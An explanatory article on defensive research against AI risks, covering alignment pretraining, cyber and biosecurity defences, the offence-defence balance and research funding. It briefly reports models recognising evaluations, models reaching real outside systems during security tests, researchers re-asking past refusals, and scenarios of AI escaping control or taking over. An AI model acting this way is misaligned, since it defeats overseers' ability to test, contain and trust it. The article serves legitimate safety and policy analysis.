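# Defensive research against AI risks: setting priorities and coordinating the work through advisory bodies and universities

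## Defensive research and the bodies that organise it

In artificial intelligence (AI), defensive research is research meant to prevent, detect, withstand or recover from harm done with or by AI systems. The harm may start with a person who misuses a system, for instance to break into a hospital's network, or with a system that malfunctions or acts against its operators' wishes. "Defensive" here means protective rather than military, although defence ministries fund some of the work and use some of the results. The subject extends beyond computer science, so a virologist who shortens the time it takes to make a vaccine may be doing defensive research, as may an official who works out how hospitals should report AI failures.

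### What the term covers

Most AI research aims to make systems more capable. Defensive research often uses the same techniques for a different purpose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda drawn up with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, and confines it to work that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". That distinction is clear enough for a tool that detects faked images, but harder to draw for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human oversight. Businesses hesitate to adopt agents partly because agents are unreliable and easy to hijack, so fixing those faults both protects users and speeds up deployment. Casper and colleagues count faster adoption as a benefit, though someone who thinks deployment is already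 too fast could see it as a drawback.

Regulation obliges people to act, while research identifies what they could usefully do, and each depends on the other. For example, Casper and colleagues judge the science of protecting children from AI-generated abuse images to be comparatively mature, but the field lacks common standards and companies that adopt them. They also think developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Their agenda leaves out policy research. A definition of defensive research that includes recovery from harm has to be somewhat broader, because recovery depends on institutions and researchers need to study how those institutions cope.

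Military research seeks an advantage over an adversary, which includes the means to attack, but a defence ministry can also fund purely protective work. For example, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran its AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, a US government agency for health research. Contestants had to repair civilian software, including programs that matter to healthcare.

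The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines defensive technologies more narrowly, as those that reduce the risks of another technology "without modifying that technology". This definition includes a vaccine but excludes a safer chatbot. The broader definition is more practical for anyone dividing a budget, since the two compete for the same money. It does require sorting the work, most usefully by where it acts: on the AI model, on the systems that an attacker might target, or on the institutions that have to deal with the consequences.

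### Research on the model

Alignment research tries to make a model behave as people intend. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to misbehave by reading about AI that misbehaves. Such text is common on the internet, in sources ranging from science fiction to safety papers. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and varied only what the training text contained about AI. Then they gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with one well-behaved and one misaligned option.

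On the main set of questions, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Filtering out most of the text about AI reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about AI systems behaving well, about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no matching documents, the rate also fell, from 40% to 6%. Much of the effect remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The models were small and chose between two written options, so the result is better evidence of how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave than of how a large agent would act over a day's work.

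Safeguards make a model harder to misuse, but how well they work depends on who has the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its developer often keeps it on company servers, where staff can filter requests and cut off abusive users. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This access is valuable to researchers, but users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model after release. Casper and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind frontier models, depending on the capability.

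In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological hazards from a model's training data, so that the safeguard would be part of the model itself. Casper and colleagues report that this made the model more than ten times as resistant to later attempts to teach it that material as treatments applied after training did. The best methods for erasing dangerous knowledge from a finished model withstand only a few hundred steps of hostile retraining. Researchers do not yet know which other kinds of knowledge can be kept out of a model by filtering.

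Evaluation measures what a model can do and what it tends to do. When the testing organisation Apollo Research evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model frequently remarked that it seemed to be in a test. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. Casper and colleagues cite this finding in calling for tests that are harder for models to recognise. The finding is also a problem for any plan that relies on testing alone to decide which models are safe to release.

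### Research on the systems under threat

Other researchers strengthen the things an attacker might use an AI model against, rather than changing the model itself. In software, this mostly means finding and repairing flaws before attackers find them. DARPA's competition is the largest trial of automating this work, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reconstruct how it worked in *SoK*. Forty-two teams entered, and seven reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked on 53 challenges for about 143 hours without human help. The 48 challenges that counted towards the score came from 24 pieces of open-source software. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credits for commercial language models.

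The organisers scored each submission by how much developer time it would save. A working patch earned up to six points, an input proving that a flaw existed earned at most two, and inaccurate submissions lowered a team's total. The organisers wrote most of the 63 planted flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that language models could not have memorised the answers. This made the contest fair, but its conditions were tidier than those facing the maintainer of a neglected program. There is also some evidence from live government systems, where two pilots helped to find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

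Defensive research can also address biological threats. If someone used AI to help make a pathogen, public health agencies would need to notice the outbreak while it was still small. Early detection networks look for dangerous biological agents, for instance in wastewater. Vaccines would help later. Governments can stockpile existing ones, and researchers can develop new ones faster, possibly with AI's help, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Neither early detection nor vaccination requires knowing which model the attacker used, and both would be useful against a natural epidemic.

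Much of this work is dual-use, meaning it can be used both to protect and to cause harm. A program that finds security flaws can help an engineer patch them or a thief break in. Who gains more depends on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to cause harm in a domain compared with how hard it is to protect against it. The balance varies between domains and can shift over time. Differential technology development means trying to influence the balance by introducing protective technologies before the dangers they address.

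Dave Chismon, a technology chief at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), thinks AI favours attackers in computer security for now, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but a defending program often gets none and has to act on live systems, where a bad patch can take down the business. Yet the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, has also stressed how much faster defenders now find and fix flaws. The maintainers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in one month, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).

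### Research on institutions

Some harm will get past safeguards and patches. Societal resilience is a society's capacity to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to harm from AI. In a cyberattack on a utility, for example, strong login checks help the utility resist, and isolating infected machines lets it absorb the shock and keep essential services running. Offline backups let it recover, and reporting the attack to a body that can learn from it is a form of adaptation.

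The idea of resilience comes from ecology and predates concern about AI. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that it could become an empty buzzword in AI governance. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) try to make it measurable in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, drawing on earlier literature that distinguishes between a society's short-term ability to cope, its longer-term ability to adjust, and its ability to change its institutions outright. In 2026, Casper and colleagues gave resilience its own chapter for the first time, on the grounds that a growing number of incidents had shown prevention was not enough.

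Incident reporting is the most familiar institutional measure. Competing aircraft manufacturers pool their accident data because a crash damages confidence in all of them, and Casper and colleagues see a similar shared interest among AI developers. The Cabinet Office is considering how operators might report near misses as well as failures. Near misses reveal weaknesses before anyone gets hurt, but an operator has little reason to volunteer one unless it trusts the recipient.

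Emergency response has had less attention. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that few people have studied how to manage incidents in which AI systems escape human control, because many assume it can't be done. Restricting or shutting down critical infrastructure might contain such a system, but would itself do serious harm. A country that could withstand the shutdown would be freer to order it. The paper argues for this kind of preparation on the grounds that it is more tractable than slowing AI development or solving alignment. It may be easier to start, but whether it would work is uncertain, since Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence that most resilience measures against AI-related harm are effective.

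### Who does what

Defensive research involves four functions: setting its direction, doing the research, paying for it and using the results. Five kinds of organisation share these functions unevenly.

An advisory body is a council, committee, panel or taskforce that advises decision-makers, usually without running research itself. It helps set the direction of research, sometimes only indirectly. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* has a panel of national nominees that gives technical feedback on drafts but does not endorse any policy.

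Think tanks, such as RAND in the United States and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, study policy problems and publish recommendations. They too mainly influence the direction of research, though they also do their own, especially on institutions.

A university centre is a research unit based in a university, or shared by several, with its own agenda and staff. It mainly does research, and it also trains the people whom the other organisations later hire. Universities can compete with industry in research. Three of the seven teams in the DARPA final were academic, and the winning team had both academic and industry members, according to Zhang and colleagues.

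Government institutes employ their own researchers and often combine several functions. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models, does its own research, makes grants and informs policymakers.

Funders include public agencies such as DARPA, companies, and charities such as the OpenAI Foundation. They also set the direction of research when they choose between proposals, regardless of what the advisers recommend.

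None of the five is mainly a user. The users are software maintainers, hospitals, utilities, AI companies and security agencies, and some of them also help with the earlier stages. The NCSC is building *Cyber Shield* (2026), a programme for AI-based detection, analysis and response. It also publishes a research problem book, and added a chapter on AI in October 2026. Most users have far less capacity for this work. Bengio and colleagues observe that each organisation tends to invest too little in resilience because the benefits spread so widely. For example, a utility that secures its network also protects its neighbours, who pay nothing towards the work.

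### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details, as Martin reported. Because testing is itself defensive research, the incidents raised doubts about whether developers could do it safely, as well as about the models. In September software makers were issuing a record number of patches, but cyberattacks had not yet risen to match. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Attackers were combining software written for authorised security testing with cheap open-weight models or resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC added that they were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and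 that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The rise therefore supports putting known protections into use at least as much as inventing new ones. The case for new research is strong where known protections are inadequate, above all in automated defence, which Chismon considers too immature to rely on. In December the NCSC issued a further warning to organisations of every kind, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

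## Whether defence deserves priority

If good security practice would stop most of the attacks the NCSC has seen, a government with limited money might reasonably spend it on getting known protections into use, or on regulating AI developers, before paying for more research. Three arguments favour giving defensive research priority anyway. The first concerns the order in which technologies arrive, the second the reluctance of firms to pay for protection that others share, and the third the short time for which restrictions on AI keep working. They rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

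### The order of arrival

The oldest argument appears in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), a survey by the philosopher Nick Bostrom of dangers that could end civilisation or permanently cripple it. Its premises are:

1. Nobody can reliably stop people from developing a technology that is feasible and commercially valuable.
2. An imperfect ban is good enough for some dangers, such as chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but for others a single breach could be fatal.
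3. Governments and funders can still affect how fast technologies develop, and therefore which come first.
4. A dangerous technology does less harm when protection against it already exists.

Bostrom argued for speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. In biology, for example, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and diagnostics to come early, and biological weapons to come as late as possible.

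History broadly supports the first premise. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* reviews attempts to ban or control technologies and finds that none was completely effective. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but code was too easy to copy across borders. A 1995 United Nations protocol against blinding laser weapons has fared better, and few armies seem to want such weapons. Sandberg concludes that bans tend to work when a technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority decides. AI meets these conditions poorly. Training the most capable models takes large data centres, which inspectors could find, but demand is enormous and anyone can run a downloaded model in private.

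Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into advice for governments, research funders and companies. Until then it had circulated mostly within a small community, as Sandbrink and colleagues remarked when they announced the paper. They distinguish three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

- **Safety technologies** modify the dangerous technology itself. Carbon capture does this for a coal-fired power station.
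- **Defensive technologies** leave the dangerous technology as it is and reduce the harm it can do. One example is encryption meant to withstand quantum computers, which could eventually break much of the encryption that people rely on.
- **Substitute technologies** provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal.

In AI, a method for aligning models is a safety technology, while a program that repairs hospital software is a defensive one. A substitute might be a narrow tool used in place of a general agent with wide powers. Defensive research in the broad sense includes safety technologies, but the distinction matters because safety and defensive technologies depend on different people. A safety technology works only if those who build or control the dangerous technology adopt it. Sandberg's example is the coded locks the United States introduced for its nuclear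 weapons in the 1960s. The armed forces resented them, put off using them for years, and may have set the codes to all zeros. A defensive technology works whichever model an attacker chooses, if the potential victims install it.

Sandbrink and colleagues set two conditions for using the approach. Someone must be able to foresee or identify a technology's impacts, and someone must be able to change its timing relative to other technologies. They find that both are "sometimes viable". *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the revised version published in a journal, renames the principle but keeps both conditions.

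Sandberg also discusses when the conditions hold. Foresight is easier when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Before anyone built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy than chemical ones. It is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, since people can watch what the early versions do.

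The Manhattan Project probably brought forward the atomic bomb by a decade or more, but it took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more encouraging precedent. Governments and companies supported it for decades before it could compete, and the price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped. A funder with less money can look for neglected fields, where early research tends to yield the largest gains. Sandberg considers it a good sign if the work is unglamorous.

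The timing of protective work is also easier to change because a useful project can go ahead if a single funder sees its value, even if all the others miss it. The same effect increases risk when many groups could each release something dangerous, since one misjudgement is enough and the chance of one grows with the number of groups.

Protection can be worth having even if it arrives after the threat. In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink and colleagues argue that their approach can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. If it couldn't, it would be of little use in computer security, where attackers are already using AI.

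### Who pays for protection

The underinvestment argument would apply even if nobody could predict the next dangerous technology. Its premises are that protection often benefits people other than the buyer, that the buyer cannot charge them for it, and that organisations mostly consider their own gains when deciding what to buy. If so, they will buy less protection than is worthwhile for everyone together, unless somebody organises or pays for the rest. Economists call something a public good if nobody can be excluded from its benefits and one person's use leaves no less for others. Bostrom applied the term to reducing existential risk and wanted an international framework for sharing the cost.

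Suppose, for example, that a tool for checking a shared piece of software costs 10 to build and is worth 3 to each of eight firms. It is worth 24 in total, so building it would leave the firms 14 better off as a group. But a firm that paid for it alone would lose 7. If all eight split the cost equally, each would pay 1.25 and come out 1.75 ahead. However, a firm that paid nothing while the other seven covered the cost would keep the full 3, so each has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

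The outcome would change if one firm were big enough to gain 11, because it would build the tool for its own benefit and the others would benefit for free. The argument also doesn't apply to protection that a seller can charge each customer for, such as antivirus software. It supports outside funding for work with widely shared benefits, like maintaining open-source programs, but not for security in general.

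In American critical infrastructure, AI adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks, according to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Underinvestment in defence would produce this pattern, but so could companies that are in a hurry or unaware of the risks.

### How long restrictions last

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) points out that many approaches to AI risk identify harmful things a model could do and then change how developers build or release it. For example, a company can block dangerous requests or limit who gets access. The third argument for defensive research is based on the limits of such measures. A company can enforce them only while it controls the model, and open-weight models with similar abilities follow some months later, with safeguards that users can remove. If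 both premises are true, restrictions delay the danger without ending it, and defences need to be ready by the time those open-weight models are released.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* adds that developers are not required to include safeguards even at the start, and that some leave them out to preserve a model's quality. Thieves could also steal a closed model. A model's security skills can serve both attack and defence, so a company cannot easily remove the harmful uses and keep the rest.

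The second premise is a factual claim, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested it for cyberattacks. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI gave open-weight and closed models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models through simulated company networks. One requires a chain of 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On that network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

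Safeguards barely slowed the researchers down. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, and they asked again. Long runs on the simulated network were also cheap, costing about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Other estimates are similar. Lyptus Research estimates that open-weight models lag the best closed models by about 5.7 months across 291 offensive security tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert, and finds that the length of task the best models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Since the lag is about the same as the doubling time, open-weight models should be able to handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives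 a gap of four to eight months for AI performance in general, using outside data.

The simulated networks had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI's results apply only to computer security and may not hold for later models. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. At the usual lag, open-weight models would have matched them between August and November, but AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

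Developing a defence a few months sooner can reduce the risk of disaster. In another invented example, attackers gain a new capability 12 months before defenders can counter it, and each of those months carries a 2% chance of disaster. The chance of getting through one month safely is 0.98, so the risk over a gap of *n* months is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, or about 21.5% for 12 months. If research produces the defence six months sooner, the risk falls to about 11.4%.

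Suppose the research also helps the attackers, perhaps because they learn where to look from the published results, and they gain their capability three months sooner. The gap becomes nine months and the risk about 16.6%, so the research is still worthwhile but loses slightly more than half its benefit. If it brought the attack forward by more than six months, it would do more harm than good. Whether a project shortens the gap therefore matters more than whether it is meant to protect.

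The calculation assumes that the monthly risk is constant and that it drops to zero as soon as an answer exists. In practice, many defences are only partly effective, and organisations can be slow to install them. The calculation still explains why a shorter open-weight lag makes defensive research more urgent, because defenders have less time to prepare before attackers can use the same capability without safeguards.

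### Defensive acceleration and the case for resilience

Defensive acceleration means deliberately speeding up the development of protective technologies, often with the help of AI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, made it a doctrine, "d/acc", in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023). A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin agreed with him that delay does harm, pointing to a century of gains in life expectancy. But he argued that direction matters as well as speed, and that pursuing profit alone will not move technology in the right direction. The ozone layer, for example, is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar power became cheap because concern about the climate drew in engineers, companies and public money.

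The "d" also stands for decentralised and democratic, and here Buterin disagrees with Bostrom, who had listed surveillance among the technologies worth promoting. Buterin objects to giving a small group great power in the hope that it behaves well, since that group may become the danger. He also thinks that people need less control over one another when protection is easy. If computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers. Defensive acceleration is therefore a political doctrine as well as a view about risk. Buterin might reject a state system that monitored all internet traffic even if it prevented many attacks. A funder can accept the arguments about timing and underinvestment without sharing the political doctrine, but some people who use the term mean both.

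Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reach a similar priority from different premises in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that aligning models and limiting their spread will be enough. They call for a broad range of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They consider resilience "the most neglected component today" and argue that it must become central. They put more weight on institutions than Buterin, who mostly writes about inventions, and they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society.

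Their claim about neglect is one of four theses behind a research organisation they were launching, so it is better treated as an informed judgement than as a measurement. Kapoor and Narayanan also explain in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* that their argument about misuse depends on the balance between offence and defence. They leave that balance an open question, and in some domains it may favour attackers.

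### Can anyone predict what research will do?

All of this assumes that people can tell protective research from dangerous research in advance. The physicist Michael Nielsen doubts that they can do so reliably. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024), he lists five technologies whose status is open to dispute: the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, missile shields, brain-computer interfaces, vaccines and geoengineering. Even a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive, may make a country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation, and its rival may act rashly before the shield is complete. Nielsen found that well-informed people often think the answer is obvious in such cases but disagree about what it is.

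Bostrom's own paper, for example, recommended developing superintelligence early, partly because it could help to build defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now call that protective, and wonders whether such judgements just follow whichever danger is getting the most attention. Experts can also miss the military uses of research. Sandberg gives the example of Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist who worked out in the 1960s how to design surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it for the stealth bomber.

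Sandberg replies that foresight can be unreliable in general but good enough in particular cases. Most people can agree that solar power is roughly beneficial and that a new long-lived poison is not. He borrows three tests for when a technical fix is likely to work. The technology should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it has succeeded, and it should build on existing methods. Repairing software flaws passes all three tests.

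Tools against misinformation do less well on the second test, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Buterin separates "cyber defense" from "info-defense" on similar grounds, because reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is in cyber defense.

Nielsen accepts that some work is clearly protective, such as developing fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft. For the rest, he recommends that several independent groups repeatedly assess whether a line of work is protective. This is a reason to prefer projects with a short and visible path to protecting someone, and to let funders stop a grant if an assessment changes.

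### Defence as a substitute for regulation

Another worry is that defensive research gives governments and companies an excuse to avoid regulating AI or slowing it down. Sandberg notes that new funding generates excitement while limits on research meet resistance. This makes it easier to win support for defence, but also makes it tempting to fund defence instead of imposing limits.

Critics of Buterin's first essay argued that if superintelligence may be only a few years away, there is no time to build all the defences, so someone also has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin considered this the most compelling criticism of the essay and conceded much of it in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). One of the two measures he discussed there is legal liability, which could extend to the owners of equipment that an AI system hijacks. Liability would also reduce underinvestment in security, because a firm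 with poor security would pay for more of the harm it causes to others.

The other measure, for use if liability proved too weak, is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an authorisation each week. Buterin regards both measures only as ways to gain time for building defences, since what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

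The gap calculation supports combining delay with defensive research. A rule that keeps a capability from attackers for four more months shortens the gap as much as research that delivers the defence four months sooner. Together, that rule and the six months gained through research cut the original 12-month gap to two months and the risk to about 4%. Delay achieves much less if defenders wait for the threat to appear before starting work, because the gap then begins later but lasts just as long.

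Sandbrink and colleagues likewise say that their approach is no substitute for broader governance. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too dismissive of bans, and compares them to the locks on a house, which are useful even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake. Politicians could still use a research programme as cover for inaction, but they would find little support for this in the main arguments for defence.

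### Paying for what firms would have bought

A grant has little effect if its recipient would have done the work anyway. Its counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. In the eight-firm example, a grant of 10 makes the tool possible when each firm gains 3. If one firm gains 11, it would have paid for the tool itself, so the same grant only saves that firm the expense.

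This objection has become more serious as funding has grown. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion for work on societal resilience. Pledged money is not yet spent, and even a large total can miss important work, but a new funder can no longer assume that a project lacks money just because it concerns resilience.

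The best reply is to fund projects that no single organisation has enough reason to pay for. AI companies have commercial reasons to stop customers' agents from being hijacked, and banks have reasons to protect their own accounts. Neither has much reason to pay for repairs to a small program that thousands of other organisations also use. The underinvestment argument is strongest for this kind of work, and a grant for it is least likely to replace private money.

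### Misaligned systems

Much defensive research assumes a human attacker with an AI tool. It might do little against an AI system that pursues its own goals, especially one more capable than the people trying to stop it. Buterin answers that such a system might take over by hacking computers, creating a plague or manipulating people, and that each route has a corresponding defence. A secure network, for example, is harder for both criminals and AI systems to break into.

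This reply is convincing for systems of roughly human ability, but less convincing for a superintelligent one, which might find a route nobody had prepared for. Buterin himself warned in 2023 that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors. In his examples of successful repair, such as cleaner air, society had decades to notice the damage and respond.

A defence that only partly works also changes the gap calculation. Suppose that after six months the defence cuts the monthly risk from 2% to 1% instead of eliminating it. The cumulative risk over the full year is then about 16.6%, compared with 11.4% for a complete defence, and it continues to grow after that.

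Sandberg would apply the argument about order to alignment itself, so that methods for making powerful AI safe arrive before powerful AI does. He considers it far more feasible to shape a capable system's goals than to confine one that misbehaves. But Nielsen points out that making one developer's system safe does not make other people's systems safe. Defences would still be useful against those.

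Defensive work and alignment research also depend on each other. Defenders increasingly rely on AI agents to find and repair flaws, and an agent that can change a hospital's software could do great damage if it were misaligned. Organisations that automate more of their defence therefore have a greater need for alignment research to succeed.

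## How to tell whether a project helps defenders more than attackers

A research project shortens the gap between a threat and its answer only if it speeds up defenders by more than it speeds up attackers. Nobody can measure this in advance, but a funder can make a reasoned estimate by asking the same questions of every proposal:

1. Who would attack whom, and what harm would they be trying to do?
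2. Does the domain already favour attackers, and why?
3. Does the tool itself help one side more than the other?
4. How soon could a rival state or a terrorist group put the result to harmful use?
5. Who will have the tool, and when?
6. Which results should the researchers publish, and to whom?

A proposal has to be specific about whom it protects and from what. The Course Correct's *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that no technology has a single balance, because the costs of attack and defence depend on who is fighting and what they want. In its invented example, a country builds walls against a hostile neighbour. A second neighbour has contagious biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make the first neighbour's attack harder, but they also reduce the second neighbour's fear and so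 make a biological attack more likely. A proposal that promises protection from "cyberattacks" is therefore too vague to assess, whereas a reviewer can start to assess one about criminals who extort money from hospitals.

### What happens when both sides invest more

Military scholars often express the offence-defence balance as a ratio of costs. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, point out that $6 million might not be just enough to overcome $2 million, since the ratio can change as both sides spend more. They propose two measures that allow for this:

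- **Ratio-for-success** is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that would give the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher value means an easier attack.
- **Success-from-a-ratio** holds the ratio between the two investments fixed, for example at one to one, and gives the success that the attacker can expect.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's main result is that in two kinds of conflict, ground invasions and the search for software flaws, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. A defender with few resources leaves gaps, and a better-equipped attacker can exploit them more fully. With enough investment, the defender closes almost all of them. France, for example, did not extend the Maginot Line, its chain of border forts, along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany exploited the gap when it invaded in 1940.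 Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

In their simple model of software, a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*, also at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*. This assumes that the defender fixes every flaw they find. The last column below assumes that they fix only half of them in time.

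| Flaws found by each side, out of 10 | Usable by the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Usable if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In this model, if defenders fix every flaw they find, the attacker has the most usable flaws when each side has found half of them, and none when each side has found them all. If defenders fix only half of what they find, better searching by both sides keeps helping the attacker until the search is complete. The attacker's total starts to fall before that point only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. A project that speeds up repairs may therefore do more good than one that speeds up the search.

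Real programs also gain new flaws as developers add code, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear. Garfinkel and Dafoe mentioned that defenders could benefit if both sides use similar automated tools, because the two sides are then more likely to find the same flaws, and defenders can fix the flaws they know about. They considered the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

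The shift from offence to defence will occur if four conditions hold. Fully protecting a point must stop any attack there. The defender must eventually be able to protect every point, and until then the attacker must be able to find gaps. An attack must matter if it succeeds at even one point and fail overall if it succeeds at none. Garfinkel and Dafoe think these conditions are unlikely to hold for missile defence but may hold for defence against drone swarms. They left attacks with pathogens to future work.

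### Where biology favours attackers

Casey Aveggio and colleagues examined biology for RAND in *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (2025). Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarises the five asymmetries they identified, of which the first four favour attackers:

- **Speed.** A pathogen multiplies and spreads by itself, while people have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.
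- **Cost.** Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Billions of vaccine doses, together with stockpiles and response staff, cost billions.
- **Range of threats.** There are more than 1,500 known human pathogens, besides any that someone might engineer. An attacker needs only one, and also chooses the time and place.
- **Tolerance of failure.** An attacker can fail and try again, but a single pathogen that gets past the defences could cause a global catastrophe.
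- **Access to knowledge and materials.** Defenders have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open. This advantage could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes expertise easier to obtain.

The list helps screen projects because it shows what a project would have to change. Developing vaccines for 1,500 pathogens one at a time could never meet Garfinkel and Dafoe's condition that the defender can protect every point. Disinfecting indoor air comes closer because it works against many airborne pathogens without anyone having to identify them first. Turner recommends this kind of broad protection.

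It is less clear how much AI has already added to attackers' advantage in biology. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that a later RAND study's lead author believed most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Waiting for clear evidence that they have been crossed would leave little time to develop protection.

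### Why computer security is harder to call

Computer security has no comparable verdict. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. Several of them conflict. An attacker needs only one success, for example, but may have to get through several layers of defence to achieve it. Attackers choose when to strike, but defenders design the network and can monitor it. Lohn concludes that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, and that how a new technology shifts the balance matters more than which side is ahead. Someone reviewing a proposal can likewise focus on which side the project would help more, rather than on which side is ahead.

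Both attackers and defenders can use AI to find flaws, so much depends on what happens after a flaw is found. Lohn's employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), expects defenders to gain more than attackers if they can keep up with faster discoveries, because defenders can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is less optimistic. It says that AI has traditionally helped defenders by letting them monitor more systems and respond in real time, but that the newest models may help attackers more.

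Slow patching is the main reason for concern. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes critical infrastructure that goes unpatched for years or even decades because some systems have to run without interruption, some depend on old software to work with other equipment, and some use programs whose developers have gone out of business. Google updates its Chrome browser frequently, so it is much less exposed. Even within computer security, the same tool for finding flaws could make browsers safer and water treatment plants less safe.

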